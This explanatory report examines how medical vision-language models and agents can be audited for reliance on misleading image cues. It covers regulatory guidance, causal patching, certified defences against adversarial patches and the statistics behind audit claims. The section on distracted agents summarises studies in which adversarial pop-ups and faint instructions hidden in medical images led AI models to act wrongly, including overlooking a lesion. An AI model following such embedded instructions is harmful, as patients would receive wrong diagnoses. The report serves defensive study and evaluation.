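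Testing whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasons requires changing those reasons. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) does this with MedGemma and LLaVA-Med by editing one attribute in the model's written reasoning, such as the size of the heart. Suitable edits existed for 89.9% of LLaVA-Med's answers but only 74.5% of MedGemma's, partly because changing one detail of MedGemma's reasoning more often left the yes-or-no answer intact. Even if the answer follows the edited text, the test shows only that the model uses what it has written. The original sentence could still have come from the wording of the question.

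Some statements in a VLM's radiology report may not rest on the image. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, check each statement separately with a method called CLEAR. CLEAR splits the report into short phrases and uses another model to find the part of the image that each phrase seems to describe. It blurs that part and has the original VLM generate the report again. It then calculates a risk score from how much the phrase changed in the new report and how much the blur reduced the match between phrase and image.

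Zou and colleagues tested CLEAR with four VLMs on four datasets. Its AUC for separating unsupported phrases from supported ones ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, and it beat every competing method in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR, its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. These scores make CLEAR useful for choosing which sentences a radiologist should check first, but they are too low for approving a report automatically. The labels marking phrases as supported or unsupported are also imperfect, because two language models assigned them by comparing each report with a reference text, without examining the X-ray.

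In a smaller test, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 correct phrases, for example replacing "left" with "right" or "mild" with "severe". Clinicians reviewed the labels. CLEAR's AUC was 0.80 for reports and 0.82 for answers to questions.

Normal findings are especially hard to check this way. If the model correctly reports no fluid around the lung, blurring the base of the lung should not make fluid appear, so the sentence will probably remain, but so will a sentence that the model includes in every report. CLEAR also depends on the other model to find the right part of the image, and it blurs the whole image when that model finds none. A changed phrase then shows that the reporting model used the image, but not which part.

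## What a certificate for a vision-language agent could rest on

A hospital that buys an AI system may want a certificate, which is a written statement, backed by tests, of what the system's answers depend on. This is hard to write for a model that gives one answer to one question, and harder for a vision-language agent, a VLM that takes several steps, such as zooming in or calling other software, before it answers. Current American and European rules do not appear to require evidence about which part of an image either kind of system uses, although manufacturers could submit it under several existing headings.

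### What regulators ask for

Under the FDA's final guidance on planned changes to a model, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The manufacturer could promise in its plan to repeat a side-marker test after every retraining.

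The broader guidance, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft recommends separate results for groups defined by characteristics that include age, sex, race, clinical site, imaging equipment and other relevant confounding factors.

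This is the closest the American documents come to an audit for shortcuts. Reporting results separately for each machine would have exposed the photoacoustic networks that classified nearly everyone scanned on one machine as ill and nearly everyone scanned on another as healthy. It would not expose a model that relies on chest drains equally at every site, unless the manufacturer treated drains as a confounding factor.

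In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about generative AI, the category that includes VLMs. The agency's page for the paper states that the paper is not guidance and does not set expectations for evidence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to assess products somewhat the way doctors are assessed, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. The tests would cover ten elements, including clinical knowledge, calibration of uncertainty and performance in different groups of patients.

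None of the ten elements addresses which part of an image a product uses. The robustness element covers repeated runs, reworded prompts and reordered inputs. Swapping a side marker would be a natural addition, since it also should not affect the answer.

The paper's element for agents also covers planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation. It adds that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished product as well as the general-purpose model inside it. An audit should also evaluate the finished product, because the prompt, image resolution and tools can all change which cues matter.

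In the EU, medical AI falls under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires clinical evidence that a product works for its intended purpose, and for most diagnostic software an independent body has to review that evidence. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, because standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that this date covers medical devices.

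A system on the market before then is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit some duties where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

The amending regulation lists the risks that the duties address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency. A shortcut could count as any of these. But a manufacturer could address all four with accuracy figures for different patient groups and a description of the model, without testing the model on images that have parts hidden or edited.

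### How the relevant region moves

Suppose an agent has to report whether a patient has a pneumothorax, on which side, and whether it has grown since the last X-ray.

| Step | Relevant region | How an outside cue could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where to zoom | The edges of both lungs | A chest drain attracts the zoom |
| Send the enlarged area to a classifier | The edge of the lung | The drain raises the classifier's score |
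| State the side | The side marker | The agent reads a stray letter elsewhere in the image |
| Compare with the earlier X-ray | The same area in both images | A different projection makes the lung look smaller |
| Write the report | None, since the agent uses its earlier results | An early mistake reappears as an established fact |

The side marker is the relevant region when the agent states the side, but an outside cue when it decides whether air is present. An auditor who hides the marker for the whole run removes evidence that the agent needs to state the side. Each step requires its own outline of the relevant region, and the auditor can't draw some of these outlines in advance because the agent decides where to look.

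Auditing only the last image the agent looks at can miss a shortcut completely. Suppose the agent's zoom includes the pneumothorax in 95% of patients with a drain and 70% of those without. When the pneumothorax is in view, the agent recognises it 96% of the time, with or without a drain. When it is out of view, the agent always misses it. Its overall sensitivity is then 91% with a drain and 67% without. An auditor who gave the agent correctly enlarged images would measure 96% in both groups and conclude that drains don't affect sensitivity.

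The auditor should therefore edit the original X-ray and let the agent run from start to finish. If erasing the drain makes the agent miss the pneumothorax, the auditor can use a form of causal patching that substitutes the results of whole steps instead of activations. The auditor repeats the run on the edited image but forces the agent to zoom where it did on the original. If the agent now finds the pneumothorax, erasing the drain caused the miss by changing where the agent zoomed. If the agent still misses it, a later step also depends on the drain.

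Some of an agent's answers will also change between runs on the same unedited image, because most VLMs choose their words partly at random. Running the agent several times on the unedited X-ray shows how often this happens.

### Agents distracted by irrelevant content

The clearest experiments on distraction test agents that operate computers. In 2024, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang added pop-ups to the screens of VLM agents doing ordinary tasks. The agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their task completion rate fell by 47%. Telling them to ignore pop-ups helped little. Zhang and colleagues designed the pop-ups as attacks, but Xinbei Ma and colleagues found that same year that unrelated content with no hostile purpose could also distract such agents, including those built on the best models then available.

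Text inside medical images can have a similar effect. Jan Clusmann and colleagues (2025) placed instructions, often too faint for a person to notice, in several types of medical image and ran 594 attacks on four VLMs. The attacks could make all four give harmful answers, such as overlooking a lesion. A medical agent can't ignore all text in an image, because it may need the side markers and dates on X-rays.

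These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the rates may not hold for current agents. They also tested conspicuous distractions or deliberate attacks, whereas a drain or a hospital's style of lettering misleads a model as a shortcut learned in training.

### Robots that follow the scene

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which a model may rely on the image and neglect the words. They used two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which receive camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's next movements. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks, kept the images unchanged, and altered the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object not in the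 scene, and deleting the instruction.

Reversed directions and missing instructions had large effects inside both models, but naming an absent object had surprisingly little. In GR00T N1.7, it had about the same effect as using a synonym, although the new instruction was impossible to carry out. The models may have inferred the task from the scene, much as a VLM can answer from a question's wording without using the image. Developers had fine-tuned both models on this benchmark, and Wulff and Cangelosi note that its limited range of layouts may let the models make up for unclear language.

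The study cannot show that a robot would have done the wrong thing. The researchers never let the models control one, and they compared each predicted movement with the original demonstration even when they had reversed the instruction. They also did not change the images, so the results do not show which part of the scene mattered.

For auditors, the most useful result concerns cost. Full causal patching needs a separate run for every activation, but attribution patching, a cheaper estimate, covers them all with two ordinary runs and one backward pass. For each activation *a*, it calculates

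estimated effect = (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) · ∂*M*/∂*a*,

where *M* is the score and the derivative comes from the corrupted run. The formula assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation changes.

Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimate against real patching in selected layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate was close to zero in four layers where the effect measured by real patching was clearly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant. A manufacturer that supports a claim with the estimate to save computation should therefore check the estimate against real patching on the same model, since good agreement on one model does not guarantee good agreement on another.

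### Who can run which audit

| Audit | What it needs | Can a buyer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image swaps, occlusion and counterfactual edits | Inputs and final answers | Yes, if the product accepts altered images |
| Testing at the buyer's hospital, including silent trials | Local images with reliable diagnoses | Yes |
| Replacing the result of one step | A log of the steps and a way to override them | Only with the manufacturer's help |
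| Dataset audits such as G-AUDIT | The training data and its records | Rarely |
| Gradient-based maps and causal patching | The model's weights and activations | Only if the weights are public |

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted their eight systems into groups using only image swaps, which a hospital considering a purchase could repeat with its own X-rays. They fixed the sorting rule before they ran the opposite-label swap, and a hospital should likewise set its pass mark in advance.

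The manufacturer may not have the weights either, because many agents use a general-purpose model that another company runs on its own servers. Innolitics describes an FDA idea for a voluntary, confidential file in which that company would disclose the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its commitments to announce updates. Such a file would help an auditor choose cues to test, but it would not make patching possible. The FDA concedes in its paper that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

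Updates are a more immediate problem, because if the other company changes its model, the agent's behaviour may change even if the manufacturer does nothing. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and a certificate would need both.

### A sample claim

An audit could support a statement like this invented one:

> Version 4.2 of the agent, with the model, prompts, tools and image settings in use on 1 October 2026, reports whether an adult's frontal chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax. The auditor tested it on one X-ray from each of 300 emergency patients with an untreated pneumothorax at hospitals A, B and C, which supplied no training data. The agent found the pneumothorax in 270 of the 300. Exchanging digital and radiopaque side markers changed none of the 300 answers. With 95% confidence, this exchange changes the answer for fewer than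 1% of such patients at these hospitals. Erasing the pneumothorax changed 258 of the 270 correct answers. Among 300 patients without a pneumothorax, the agent gave 21 false alarms. The claim does not cover other cues, other hospitals or later versions.

The 1% comes from the probability of seeing no changes in 300 independent trials. If the exchange changed the answer for a share *p* of patients, that probability would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1% it is 0.049, so a true rate of 1% or more would produce no changes less than 5% of the time. The exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. For *n* trials with no changes, the limit is about 3/*n*.

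The result with the erased pneumothorax is just as important, because a model that ignores the image never changes its answer when the marker changes. LLaVA-Med, which always answered Yes, kept all 1,068 of its correct answers in the same-label swap. If those cases were independent, they would support an upper limit of 0.3%, lower than the one in the sample claim, and only the model's failure to react to the disease would show that it is useless.

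The limit also weakens quickly when the conditions are less favourable.

| Result | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 patients, no changed answers | 1.0% |
| 300 patients, one changed answer | 1.6% |
| 300 X-rays from 100 patients, no changes, if each patient's X-rays always behave alike | 3.0% |
| Five cues with 60 patients each, no changes | 4.9% for each cue |
| 15 patients X-rayed with a portable machine, no changes | 18% |

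With one changed answer, the auditor would need 473 patients to support a limit of 1%. The auditor has to fix the number of patients beforehand, because adding patients until the limit is low enough makes the stated confidence too high.

The row for portable machines shows how an overall limit can hide a serious fault. If 15 of the 300 patients had a portable X-ray, the data are compatible with a marker that changes almost one answer in five in that group. These may be the sickest patients. An auditor who suspects that the marker has a larger effect in this group should recruit 300 patients from it.

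Testing several cues on the same patients raises the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong. With three cues, an audit needs 408 patients to support a 1% limit for each cue with 95% overall confidence.

Calculating an interval by resampling patients normally works well when some patients have several X-rays, but not when the audit finds no failures. Lotfinia and colleagues used this method, and LLaVA-Med's interval ran from 0.0% to 0.0% because a change that never occurred can't appear in any resample. In such cases, the auditor should use one X-ray per patient and the exact formula instead.

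The sample claim names its hospitals because 300 patients at three hospitals are a sample of only three hospitals. Even if the auditor had picked the three at random and the agent had passed at each, it could still fail at up to 63% of all hospitals. Testing more patients at the same three hospitals would not lower that figure.

### Formal certificates against small changes

Testing a model on a sample can only bound how often a cue changes its answer. For some classifiers, a formal certificate can prove that no change within a small patch of a particular image alters the answer. Computer security researchers developed these methods to defend against adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a model.

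One method, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, classifies an image many times, each time showing only a narrow vertical band, and takes a vote. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and a 4-pixel band starts at each column, wrapping around at the right edge. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. At worst it moves 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If "pneumonia" wins by 25 votes to 7, a patch of that size can at worst reduce the result to 17 to 15.

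Levine and Feizi's classifier correctly labelled 83.8% of small everyday photographs, and for 57.6% of the photographs they could prove that the label would stay correct under any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method by Chong Xiang and colleagues, instead uses masks chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch of a given size. If the model gives the correct answer under every possible pair of masks, the method's final answer is provably correct for any such patch. On larger photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the method's answer was provably correct for 62.1% of images when the patch covered 2% of the image.

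A certificate of this kind would be strong evidence about side markers, because most would fit inside such a patch. The auditor would not need to suspect the marker or draw a convincing replacement. But a chest drain or wires can cross much of the image, and projection and scanner noise affect all of it. Each band in the vote could contain enough noise to identify the scanner, as small squares of tissue did in the photoacoustic study. A classifier that always answers Yes would also receive a certificate for every image.

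A certificate can also conflict with detecting small lesions. On a chest X-ray of 35 by 43 cm, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 5.5 cm wide, while a lung nodule is at most 3 cm. If a certificate proves that the model would still answer "no nodule" under any such patch, it also proves that the model would miss a nodule that fits inside one. For this task, the certificate should cover only patches outside the lungs.

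Both methods choose from a fixed list of labels, but an agent writes free text and selects its own views. An auditor could treat the whole agent as one classifier by recording only its final yes or no. With 36 masks, testing every mask and every pair of masks takes 666 runs per X-ray, or about 11 hours at one minute per run, which is feasible for a few images but not for every patient.

### Mechanism or outcomes

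Some people would judge medical AI only by whether patients do better. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments, such as aspirin, before anyone understood how they worked, and that reliable results should count for more than explanations. A treatment whose mechanism seems sound can also harm patients. In a 1989 trial, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, as doctors had hoped, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not.

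This side can also point to the limits of the audits. Experts disagree about which region is relevant, evidence outside it may be medically valid, and auditors test only the cues they think of. A strict rule could keep a useful product from patients because its model relies on something harmless outside that region. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports basing the evidence required on a product's risk, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

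Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, would move much of the burden to monitoring after sale. It argues that a study before sale covers one version in one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. In its discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

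However, monitoring finds a shortcut only after it has affected patients. Suppose an agent's sensitivity for pneumothorax falls from 90% to 70% when a hospital changes its side markers, and the hospital sees one pneumothorax a day. Detecting the fall with 80% probability takes about 24 cases, or more than three weeks. By then the agent has missed about five patients whom it would otherwise have found. Somebody also has to check the X-rays that the agent called normal, or the hospital won't know about the misses. Swapping the markers on stored X-rays would reveal the same fault in an afternoon.

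Outcome studies can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital in the trial. The melanoma classifier that treated ink as a sign of cancer was already approved in Europe, so ordinary evidence of performance had not revealed the problem.

The aspirin argument is also weaker against these audits than against explanations. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that doctors should not rely on heat maps to justify individual decisions and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Oakden-Rayner had earlier led the study that exposed the chest drain problem by comparing a model's results in patients with and without drains. Exchanging a marker is validation in the same sense, because it measures what the product does under a condition that may occur in practice, without requiring anyone to understand how the model works.

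Regulators could therefore reasonably require tests for cues that have already misled models for the same task, such as drains for pneumothorax or ink for melanoma. These tests cost little compared with a clinical trial, and the manufacturer could repeat them after each update. A model whose answer changes with the cue could still be approved if the manufacturer can show that the cue is valid evidence or that the effect is harmless. Regulators would still depend on outside hospitals and monitoring to find cues that nobody has thought of. No current audit can support a general requirement to prove that a model uses only the relevant region.
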